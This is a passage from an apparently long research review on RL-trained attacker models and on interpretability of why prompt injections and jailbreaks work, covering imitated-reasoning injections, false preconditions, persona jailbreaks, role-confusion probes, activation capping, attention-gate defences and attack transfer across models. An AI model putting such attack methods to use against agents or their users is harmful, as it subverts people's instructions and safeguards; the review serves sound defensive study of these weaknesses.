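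Choosing the right style also helped only slightly. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the trained experts succeeded on the first attempt for 55.8% of requests with random styles and 58.7% when the bandit chose the style, a difference of three requests.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, let the attacker invent its own strategies in a form people can read. One copy of the language model Vicuna-7B writes a strategy in words, and a second copy uses it to rephrase a harmful request. Reinforcement learning changes only the first copy. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the 100 best strategies succeeded on 13.5% of unseen requests on average, compared with 0.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

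Because the second copy reads the strategy, a researcher can replace that strategy with a different one and see how the attack changes. However, the reward makes it harder to tell what a strategy reveals about the target. A strategy earns one point if it breaks a deliberately weakened copy of the target and two if it breaks the real target as well. Some of the strategies the attacker uses most may therefore work only on the weakened copy.

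### Written reasoning

When an attacker reasons in text before it attacks, as GPT-Red does, its reasoning can contain strategies it considered or rejected, and predictions about the target that later attempts confirm or refute. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the attacker finds a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contains it. Nobody could recognise this method from the final message alone. The paper prints such examples but apparently does not study the attacker's reasoning systematically.

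The attacker's written reasoning may not state the real cause of a choice, because the reward depends on the attack and not on whether the explanation is accurate. When an attack succeeds, training makes the whole sequence more probable, including the reasoning before the attack. If the successful attempts usually include a remark that the target respects authority, but the attacks really work because of their layout, training will reinforce both the remark and the layout. An attacker that has collapsed onto one strategy may also use it regardless of its reasoning, and its remarks about the target may repeat general knowledge about language models.

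Researchers can test whether the attacker's written reasoning influences its attacks by editing that reasoning. Suppose the attacker writes that the target gives in to legal notices, and then produces a legal notice in 80 of 100 samples. A researcher edits the sentence to say that the target ignores legal notices and draws another 100 samples. If 78 still contain a legal notice, the sentence had little effect on the attacker's choice. If the number falls to 20, the sentence influences the attacker, but the original claim about the target may still be wrong.

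An attacker's predictions about which attacks will work are easier to check than its explanations of why they work. A researcher can ask the attacker to rank ten draft attacks by how likely they are to succeed, then run each one against the target many times. An accurate ranking is evidence that the attacker knows something useful about the target, even if its stated reasons are wrong. The researcher should also have the starting model, the attacker before training, rank the same drafts, since it may do equally well from general knowledge.

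### Comparing activations before and after training

Model diffing is the study of how training changes a model's internals. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which parts changed most, but not what the change means. Researchers therefore usually run both models on the same text and subtract their activations at the same layer and position:

δ = activation after training − activation before training

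Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to 33 models, none of them an attacker. Each had learned one narrow thing from examples. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a game with a secret word, and one to love cats. The test had four steps:

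1. Run each model and its predecessor on 10,000 unrelated texts and average δ at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer.
2. Translate the averages into tokens. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to what the model had learned.
3. Add a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which is called steering. The answers began to resemble the training data, so a request for a joke about a barista produced a text about baking.
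4. Give these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which can put up to five questions to both models and must then say what the training was for.

The agent that could see internals identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but saw no internals. Both did worse on specific details, earning high grades for 30% and 1% of models respectively. An attacker's broad purpose is already known, since it is trained to write attacks. Its target's weaknesses would be among the specific details.

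Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting to an idea that all the training examples share. When they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its old value, the models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. When half the data was unrelated, the agent on average failed to identify even the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

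These results suggest that different attackers might leave very different traces. A collapsed attacker such as RL-Hammer learns from its own nearly identical texts, which resembles narrow fine-tuning. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve abilities such as instruction following and honesty, so GPT-Red's trace could be faint.

How a model learns a behaviour also affects how easily that behaviour can be detected inside the model, even when the behaviour itself stays the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods and tried to make each quirk appear equally often in every version. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations,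 identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and barely changed it in four. None of the seven methods was reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, which is how most attackers learn.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

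An average difference can blend several changes. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works much like the dictionary of attack skills in RETA, except that it breaks down activations instead of descriptions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has one output vector for the model before training and another for the model after it, and the relative size of the second shows where the feature belongs:

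score = size after / (size before + size after)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a score near 1 means only the trained model uses it.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same models on the same mathematics problems. Imitating worked solutions produced many features with scores near 0 or 1, but reinforcement learning produced few. If attackers are similar, training mostly changes when and how strongly they use existing features, so a search for entirely new features would find little.

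Shi and colleagues therefore also looked for existing features that fire more strongly after training, using questions that the trained model answers correctly and the original gets wrong. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in another. Switching them off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, and amplifying them in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their answers. These figures overstate the effect. The trained models started with every answer right and the originals with every answer wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. On a four-option question, replacing a wrong answer with one of the others at random gives the right one a third of the time.

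Researchers could apply the same method to scenarios where the trained attacker succeeds and its starting model fails. If amplifying a feature in the starting model made its attacks work against this target but not against others, that would be good evidence that the feature reflects a weakness of the target.

The text used to train the crosscoder would also have to include attack scenarios. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations from general web pages and chats, where a feature that fires only while an attacker writes an injection would hardly appear. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be a roundabout way to study the change between models, and that using direct differences may work better.

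### Probes for expected success

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

A researcher fits *w* and *b* to attempts with known outcomes and then tests the probe on new ones.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem before it wrote anything. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing. For the model where the probe reached 0.91, however, a classifier given only the words of the problem reached 0.86. Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. For one model, the probe's AUROC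 fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high. Attackers that reason at length or test several drafts would probably be hard to predict in advance for the same reason.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such predictions to a small set of "value neurons", whose activations predict the expected reward from the current state of the reasoning. If an attacker has similar neurons, a researcher could make it write a strategy that it normally avoids and check whether the neurons predict a high reward. An attacker trained with PPO, like the one in *AUTO-RT*, would be convenient to study because PPO, unlike GRPO, already trains a separate predictor of reward.

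The probe is trained on the target's actual successes and failures, so it could pick up a weakness from those outcomes even if the attacker's activations only represented the text of the attack. A researcher can check for this by training an identical probe on the starting model's activations as that model reads the same attacks. If the probe on the trained attacker scores 0.80 and the one on the starting model scores 0.78, the attacker's training added almost nothing to what the probe can predict. The probe should also be tested on strategies absent from its training data, because otherwise it may only have learned which strategies usually work.

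### Evidence so far

No study seems to have applied model diffing or probes to the activations of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The closest studies each do only part of this.

| Study | What the models had learned | Whose activations |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Narrow topics, from examples | The trained models' |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Quirks, from examples or preferences | The trained models' |
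| Shi and colleagues | Mathematics, partly by reinforcement learning | The trained models' |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics and coding, with no comparison before and after training | The models' own |
| Yan and colleagues | The board game Diplomacy, by reinforcement learning | Those of a separate model reading the transcripts |

The last study comes closest to an attacker's situation, since Diplomacy players negotiate with and sometimes betray one another. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model to play Diplomacy with GRPO, then passed its transcripts, including its reasoning, through sparse autoencoders built for a different model, Gemma 3. The features therefore describe patterns in the text rather than what happened inside the player. The approach suits attackers whose weights are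 secret, but it only analyzes what they write.

The study also shows that people can judge such findings poorly. Three developers of the game environment rated hypotheses about how the player had changed during training, and found those from a model that summarised the transcripts the most helpful, slightly ahead of those from grouped features. But when a model used each hypothesis to tell early transcripts from late ones, only three of the 14 summary hypotheses gave a significant improvement, compared with 26 of the 29 from grouped features. Explanations of an attacker's internals should be tested in a similar way, even when they seem plausible.

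### An experiment with planted weaknesses

Such a test needs targets whose weaknesses are known in advance:

1. Make 24 copies of one open-weight model and train a different harmless weakness into each. One copy might obey injections attributed to a librarian, another those that appear in a table. Give half the copies a second, less reliable weakness.
2. Adjust the training until the main weaknesses are about equally strong, as Szablewski and colleagues did with their quirks. The untrained attacker should hit each weakness occasionally. At one success in 200 attempts, about 4% of groups of eight would give GRPO something to learn from.
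3. Train an attacker on each copy from the same starting model, with several random seeds, and keep the full logs.
4. Give one team of analysts the logs. Give a second team the logs and the trained attackers' internals, and a third the logs and the internals of the starting model. All get the same time and the same number of queries to the target.
5. Have each team name the weaknesses, and have someone who doesn't know which team wrote an answer compare it with the list.

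The third team is included because extra material might help simply by suggesting more ideas. The second team would have to beat both of the others to show real insight. Suppose it identifies the main weakness in eight targets where the first team misses it, and the reverse happens in only one. A difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

The second weaknesses would be more interesting. If an attacker dropped one early for a stronger one, the few successes would still be in the log, but a team might find them sooner from a feature that training had strengthened in the attacker. Counting false findings is just as important, because a team that lists every weakness it can imagine will include the right ones.

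### The attacker's habits or the target's flaws

Even a clear trace may reveal only the attacker's writing style. A feature for authoritative language could become stronger because the target defers to authority, because the prompt specifies an authoritative tone, or because any training to write injections strengthens it. Steering the attacker with that feature would produce more authoritative attacks in all three cases, so steering can't distinguish between them.

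Training several attackers from the same starting model, each against a different target, can help separate these explanations. The attackers start with the same habits and prompt, so a change that appears in only one of them probably comes from its target. The invented figures below show how much training strengthened three features.

| Attacker's target | Authority | False preconditions | Switching language |
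|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak to false preconditions | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| B, weak to switching language | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| C, no planted weakness | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, but with random rewards | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second and third columns identify the planted weaknesses. The first column, the authority feature, is high in every row, which could mean that all three targets defer to authority, as copies of one model might. But the feature became almost as strong in the last row, where the rewards contained no information about the target, which makes it more likely that appealing to authority is a habit of the attackers. Subtracting the average of all the attackers would have removed the feature in either case, which could have hidden a weakness the targets share. Each row also needs several seeds, because RL-Hammer's strategy changed even when only the seed did.

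Comparing targets takes less work when a single attacker has trained against many of them. In the run by Wallace and colleagues with nine frozen targets, one attacker faced all nine, so its weights mix what it learned from each. But a researcher could give it the same scenario with two different targets, let it test the same drafts on both, and compare its activations just before it writes the final attack. The weights are identical in both cases, so any consistent difference must come from the targets' replies. The difference might reflect only the style of those replies, such as one target's longer refusals. To check, the researcher could copy the differing activations from one case into the other and see whether the attacker switches to the strategy that works on the target those activations came from.

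## From a strategy to its cause inside the target

A trained attacker can show that false preconditions work against a target without showing why. If a fake error message succeeds on the bicycle page, there are at least two possible explanations. The target may obey anything that looks like a software notice, or it may accept any step that supposedly has to come before the user's task. More successes of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

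New attacks can, because the two explanations predict different results. Suppose a researcher writes four versions of the injection and gets these (invented) success rates:

| | With a precondition | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a software notice | 80% | 15% |
| Ordinary prose | 75% | 10% |

Removing the precondition costs 65 percentage points and removing the look of a notice costs five, which favours the second explanation.

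An explanation of the cause should pass two tests. It should predict which new attacks succeed, and changing the supposed cause should change the success rate. The second test is needed because, if the attacker always writes its preconditions in formal language, formality will predict success as well as the preconditions do. The most direct way to run that test is to keep the attack's text the same and change the part of the target's processing that supposedly lets the attack work. The target must still do its ordinary work afterwards, since a badly damaged model would also stop following injections.

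### Text that imitates the target's reasoning

GPT-Red's imitated reasoning is the best case to examine because another team studied the same family of attacks from the target's side. The planted search result in Wallace and colleagues' main example combines realistic content, an invented policy, reasoning about that policy and a command. Any of these four parts could have been essential to the attack.

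Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) independently found this family and analyzed it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers called role tags that separate system instructions, user messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies and the output of tools. The model should act on a user's request but treat a tool's output only as information. Ye and colleagues propose that models infer a passage's role largely from how it sounds, and give it that role's authority regardless of its tags. They call this role confusion.

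The attack needs no training. A helper model receives a harmful request and samples of reasoning in the target's style, then writes false reasoning that concludes the request is allowed. Across 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models, the attack worked about 60% of the time, while the plain requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time on any model.

Two changes to the false reasoning narrowed down the cause. The attack worked about as often with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, as with a plausible one (60% and 63%). When another model reworded the reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The attack therefore depends heavily on style and hardly at all on whether the invented policy is plausible. Nobody could have learned this from GPT-Red's printed attacks. Some justification may still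 be necessary, since all these versions included one.

### Measuring role confusion

To see what happens inside the target, Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise roles. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag and fitted the probes to the resulting activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only what the tags do to the activations. "CoTness" (from "chain of thought") is the probability the probes give that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, and "Userness" is the same for user messages.

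They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything tagged as the user's | 85% |

In the last row, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%, although every tag marked it as the user's. In four models, text that users had written likewise kept a Userness of 76% to 88% when it was inside tool tags, where an injection would be.

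Style therefore moves the activations in the same direction as a tag does, and it outweighs the tag. The activations could still contain information about the true source in directions that a linear probe doesn't measure.

The false reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, and rewording the false reasoning reduced its average to 29%. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by CoTness, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%. That gap may overstate how well CoTness predicts success, because a measure that only told the original style from the reworded one would produce most of it. The 626 attempts are the 313 requests in both styles, probably all from one open-weight model, and the original style succeeded against both open-weight models in the experiment more than 80% of the time.

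In a second, more convincing test, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates that introduce the same command, to send a secret file to a stranger, in different ways. Some state that the command comes from the user, and others copy the chat formatting of other models. They measured Userness only on the command, whose wording never changed. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Userness also predicted success among the templates that claimed to speak for the user, so it provides information beyond a reader's label for the strategy.

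Probes of this kind did less well in another test. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to measure how far two models represent untrusted text as system instructions, using attacks and harmless texts built on the same templates. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. The test, which the paper describes as exploratory, measured a different role from the ones Ye and colleagues used.

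### What the attacker's discovery added

The rewording experiment is a causal test of style, but only an indirect test of role confusion. Rewording the text may also have changed things other than CoTness, such as how confident the passage sounds. A direct test would keep the attack word for word and lower the CoTness of the planted tokens inside the model. If the attack's success rate then fell from 61% to about 10%, the representation would be the cause. Raising the CoTness of the reworded version should have the opposite effect. Ye and colleagues varied the style and the declared roles in the text, but did not alter the representation in this way.

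GPT-Red showed what the probes could not, that imitated reasoning defeats production models in realistic agent tasks. It learned the attack from reward alone, without a theory of roles. It is reasonable to infer that GPT-5.1 fails for the same reason as the four models Ye and colleagues probed, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, but outsiders cannot confirm this with probes because they cannot read GPT-5.1's activations.

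GPT-Red's success didn't show which part of the text mattered or whether the target mistook the text's source. It also couldn't show that injections written in a user's voice might exploit the same confusion. GPT-Red may have found the strategy easily partly because it started as GPT-5.5, so it presumably reasons in a style close to that of its targets. An attacker from another model family might have needed much longer to find the same weakness.

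### Do classes of attack match steps in the target?

If each class of attack interfered with its own step in the target's processing, a list of strategies would nearly be a list of causes. PIAtlas links its six classes of attack to a sequence of six decisions. Damianakis and Psounis call this sequence "a functional abstraction, not a layer order", but they cite interpretability research to support its parts. Their evidence for the decision about a text's source is research on role confusion, and two other pieces of evidence come from research on jailbreaks.

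An attacker can influence the form of the reply by forbidding refusal or dictating the opening words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests produced similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, the similarity depended on whether the model was going to refuse.

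They derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two points. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

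This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but the refusal direction may not represent a decision to refuse. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao's team accepted that the direction may work at a shallower level, by prompting words that express refusal. The team's conference slides fit that reading. For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction is paired with the answer "No", which is the wrong answer about whether the request is harmful.

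Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. That supports separate steps, but it doesn't show that each class of attack acts on only one of them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested this more directly, measuring both directions for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
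|---|---|---|
| Setting a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The three kinds clearly differ inside the model, but not in the way PIAtlas would suggest. PIAtlas puts personas in the class that changes the situation in which the target judges a request, yet here the persona left the judgment of harm intact and suppressed refusal. Persona prompts may also order the model not to refuse, which could account for this. Hiding the request in code affected both the harm and refusal signals. The second row also fits poorly with the idea that a jailbreak works by suppressing refusal, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

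Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and during the reply. Average jailbreak success fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level on both main models. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the coupling may not explain the whole drop. The earlier *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks usually lower the harmfulness signal, but the types that lower it most are not the most successful.

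### The Assistant Axis

The other support concerns the situation or role that a prompt describes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models while each played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while it answered normally. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for normal answers. This gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant persona.

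Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, whereas the same harmful questions without a persona drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made the jailbreaks less successful. Lu and colleagues then developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from that end:

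*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* the axis and τ a floor. If the floor is 5, capping raises an activation that measures 2 along the axis to 5 and leaves one that measures 7 unchanged. Capping some of the middle and later layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and left scores on four ability tests almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues chose the settings that performed best, so the effect on new jailbreaks may be somewhat smaller.

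This passes the second test for an explanation, because the failure rate fell while the text stayed the same. It predicts less well. A model's position on the axis after one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered harmful questions on the next turn, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant role seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the character the model adopts then affects whether it happens.

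Lu and colleagues tested capping on persona jailbreaks and on conversations in which models drift out of character. To show that personas act on a separate step, a study would also need to include attacks that capping doesn't stop. Suppose capping cut the success rate of persona attacks from 80% to 30% but left that of forged user messages at 70%, while lowering Userness stopped the forged messages but didn't affect persona attacks. That would be strong evidence for two mechanisms. If capping reduced both kinds of attack equally, they might share a mechanism, or capping might make the model more cautious in general. The studies behind the six decisions used different models and mostly different attacks, so their results can't be combined to make this comparison.

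### Changing attention inside the target

*Heads of Security* describes an intervention on the target followed by training new attackers against the result. It acts on attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it handles each new one. A model has many attention heads, and each gives every earlier token a weight. The defence labels tokens as trusted (the system's and user's text and the model's own output), untrusted (usually tool output) or formatting. It then learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each head and each pairing of labels:

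new weight ∝ old weight × gate

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injection. With a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the injection, the request's share becomes 0.5/0.55, or 91%, and the injection's becomes 0.05/0.55, or 9%.

Training changes only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B. It uses pairs of replies, one that follows the user and one that follows an injection. The paper compares the gates with SecAlign, a defence that uses the same kind of data but adjusts the model's weights much more broadly. The researchers used RL-Hammer's method to train a new attacker for each version of the target, then tested every attacker on every version. The table shows the attackers' success on 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

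| Attacker trained against | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with attention gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, the best attackers reached 99%, 82% and 1% respectively.

The 3% in the last row may reflect failed training as much as a robust target. That attacker succeeded against the gated model only 3.2% of the time during training, so about three in four groups of eight attacks would contain no success against it. It succeeded 98.4% of the time against its easy second target and must have learned mainly from that. The attacker trained on SecAlign performed better, which also suggests that failed training contributed to the low figure. Against the gated Llama model, the attacker had no recorded success in training.

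GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason less before it acts, gives a fairer comparison because the attacker succeeded against the gated model 40% of the time in training and so had plenty to learn from. On the new goals, it succeeded 36% of the time, while attackers trained in the same setting succeeded 82% of the time against SecAlign and 98% of the time without a defence. The gates still help a great deal, but much of the weakness remains.

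### What the gates show about the location of the weakness

In this kind of model, information passes between tokens only through attention. Blocking enough attention to untrusted text was therefore bound to stop injections, but it would also stop the model from reading its web pages. The informative test is whether a selective change can stop the injections without impairing the model's ability to read the pages.

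*Heads of Security* tests this by replacing the learned gates with one fixed setting for all heads. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo with ready-made attacks:

| Attention to untrusted text | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned separately for each head | 1.1% | 59.6% |
| Weight cut to about 24% in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| Weight cut to about 9% in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% |

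So part of the weakness lies in how particular heads carry instructions from the untrusted text to the places where the model decides what to do. But the separation is not perfect. With no attack present, the gates lowered the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

The weakness also doesn't seem to be in one place. Most gates turn attention away from untrusted text, but a minority turn it towards that text. On a set of emails containing injections, the undefended model obeyed the injection 0.86% of the time and reported it 11% of the time. With only the gates that turn attention away, it obeyed 0.31% of the time and reported 3.6%. With only the gates that turn attention towards the text, it obeyed 0.32% of the time and reported 28%. The gates that turn attention away may make injections less influential, and the others may make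 them easier to notice. Obedience was too rare in all three cases to show much about how well each group protects the model, but the difference in reporting is large.

When the researchers repeated the role probes with the gates in place, GPT-OSS-20B recognised tool output better and injected commands had lower Userness. An intervention inside the model had lowered both role confusion and attack success, which the experiments of Ye and colleagues had not shown. But the gates alter attention throughout the model, so some other change may have stopped the attacks and lowered Userness as a side effect.

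An attacker with access to the weights could still break the gated model, although it needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time. The injected text can therefore still affect the model's actions by some route.

### Why strategies need not match mechanisms

A single strategy can exploit several mechanisms. When Ye and colleagues planted imitated reasoning with a command in a web page, the reasoning had a CoTness of 84% and the command had a Userness of 51%. The target seems to have mistaken the reasoning for its own thoughts and, less completely, the command for the user's words, though a reader would probably record the attack as one strategy.

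Different strategies can also exploit the same mechanism. Copying a user's style and declaring that a passage comes from the user both raise Userness, though PIAtlas might label them differently. Position can also matter. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears, the less models represent it as system instructions, and that adding system tags makes no difference.

The number of strategies is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. Three weaknesses can be exploited alone or together in seven combinations, so seven distinct strategies might come from only three weaknesses. A single strategy with many wordings might also exploit three weaknesses.

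Altering a supposed cause to test it can mislead when an attack involves more than one mechanism. Suppose an attack can succeed through either of two mechanisms, each of which works 60% of the time independently of the other. Together they give a success rate of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Blocking either one lowers the rate only to 60%, so each looks like a minor cause. If the attack instead needs both mechanisms, blocking either one reduces success to zero, so each looks like the whole cause. Researchers can tell these cases apart by blocking the mechanisms separately and then together.

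With an open-weight target, researchers could also group attacks by how they respond to such interventions instead of by wording. Attacks that fail when Userness falls but still work under capping would form one group, whatever strategies they appear to use. This method can only separate mechanisms that researchers have thought to alter. Attacks that use an unknown mechanism would keep working under every intervention, and those would be the ones to study next.

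## Whether the findings hold for other models and help to repair the target

Suppose the four versions of the injection have convinced a researcher that the target fails because it accepts any step presented as coming before the user's task. The finding would be more useful if the attack also worked on other models, if those models failed for the same reason, and if training the target to resist false preconditions protected it from attacks nobody has written yet. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so success on other models doesn't establish the other two.

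Suppose the researcher runs the same four versions on another model. The figures for model A come from the earlier example, and all of them are invented.

| Version of the injection | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Software notice with a precondition | 80% | 70% |
| Software notice without one | 15% | 65% |
| Ordinary prose with a precondition | 75% | 12% |
| Ordinary prose without one | 10% | 8% |

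The original attack, a notice with a precondition, works on both models, but the explanation for why it works holds only for model A. Model B follows almost anything that looks like a software notice.

An explanation can also hold for a model that resists the attack. In Go, the ring attacker won few games against programs that people could beat with the same strategy. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public prompt-injection competition and released 95 attacks that beat a Qwen model but no closed-source model. The closed-source models may still have the weakness that these attacks exploit, but respond to different wording. The number 95 does not show how often attacks fail to transfer, because the released set contains only attacks that failed to transfer.

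A repair can fail even if the explanation is right, because the target may learn to recognise a few phrases instead of false preconditions in general. It can also work when the explanation is wrong, because training on any injections might make the target less likely to follow instructions in web pages, whether or not they involve false preconditions.

### One attacker, six new models

The best evidence that a trained attacker can work on new models comes from Yin and colleagues. They ran the *Climbing the Hill* attacker, as it stood after its last stage of training, which was against GPT-5.6-Terra, on six models it had never trained against. The test used all 560 injection cases in AgentDyn, whose tasks involve code repositories, shopping and daily errands. The attacker had trained only on the repository tasks, so the last column of the table excludes them, using the separate results for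 each domain.

| Target | Single attempts | Within ten attempts | Within ten, new domains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained against) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 91% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 32% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20% |

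Before training, the same attacker succeeded against only one of the six models, Muse-Spark-1.2, and in only 0.2% of cases within ten attempts. AgentDyn's standard attack worked 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model and never on the others. These low rates make the trained attacker's success more convincing than Slingshot's success against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which an untrained attacker could also often beat. The Qwen result also matters because the model's defence, SecOPD, was designed to resist attackers that adapt.

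How closely a new target is related to Terra, the training target, is a poor predictor of the attacker's success. The attacker did slightly better against GPT-6-Luna, a later-generation model, than against Terra. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of Terra's generation, it succeeded in only 7.3% of cases within ten attempts.

The attacker's successes against GPT-6-Luna are also concentrated in certain tasks. If each attempt had the same 21.4% chance of working on every task, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 91% of cases (1 − 0.786^10). The actual figure was 47.3%, so the attacker succeeds repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 80.0% of the repository tasks and 15.0% of the shopping tasks.

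Differences between tasks were just as large on AgentDojo, which none of the attackers had trained on. The Terra attacker beat Terra in 29.9% of cases overall, but in 91.4% of those set in the messaging service Slack and only 17.7% of those set in an office workspace. Any explanation of Terra's weakness would have to account for this difference between settings.

Yin and colleagues conclude that their training produces attack skills that transfer to other models. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that the seven models fail for the same reason. The attacker's injections tend to combine a false precondition, a rewritten version of the user's request and a confident tone, and different models may respond to different parts. Removing each part in turn and testing the result on every model would show whether they do.

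### Later versions and reasoning effort

Yin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker stays useful after a developer updates the target model. They trained the Terra attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, then ran it unchanged against Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection.

| Attacker | Muse-Spark-1.2, within ten attempts | Muse-Spark-1.3, within ten attempts |
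|---|---|---|
| Trained up to Terra | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Trained further on Muse-Spark-1.2 | 82.3% | 73.9% |

Version 1.3 resists both attackers better than version 1.2, which fits Meta's description. But most of what the second attacker gained from training against version 1.2 still worked on version 1.3, so the update left much of the weakness in place.

It is less clear whether this weakness is specific to Muse-Spark. The extra training might have made the attacker better against every model, as the Terra stage also raised its success against GPT-5.6-Luna. Running the second attacker against GPT-6-Luna would help settle this. If its success there stayed near 47% while its success against Muse-Spark doubled, the extra training must have taught it something specific to Muse-Spark.

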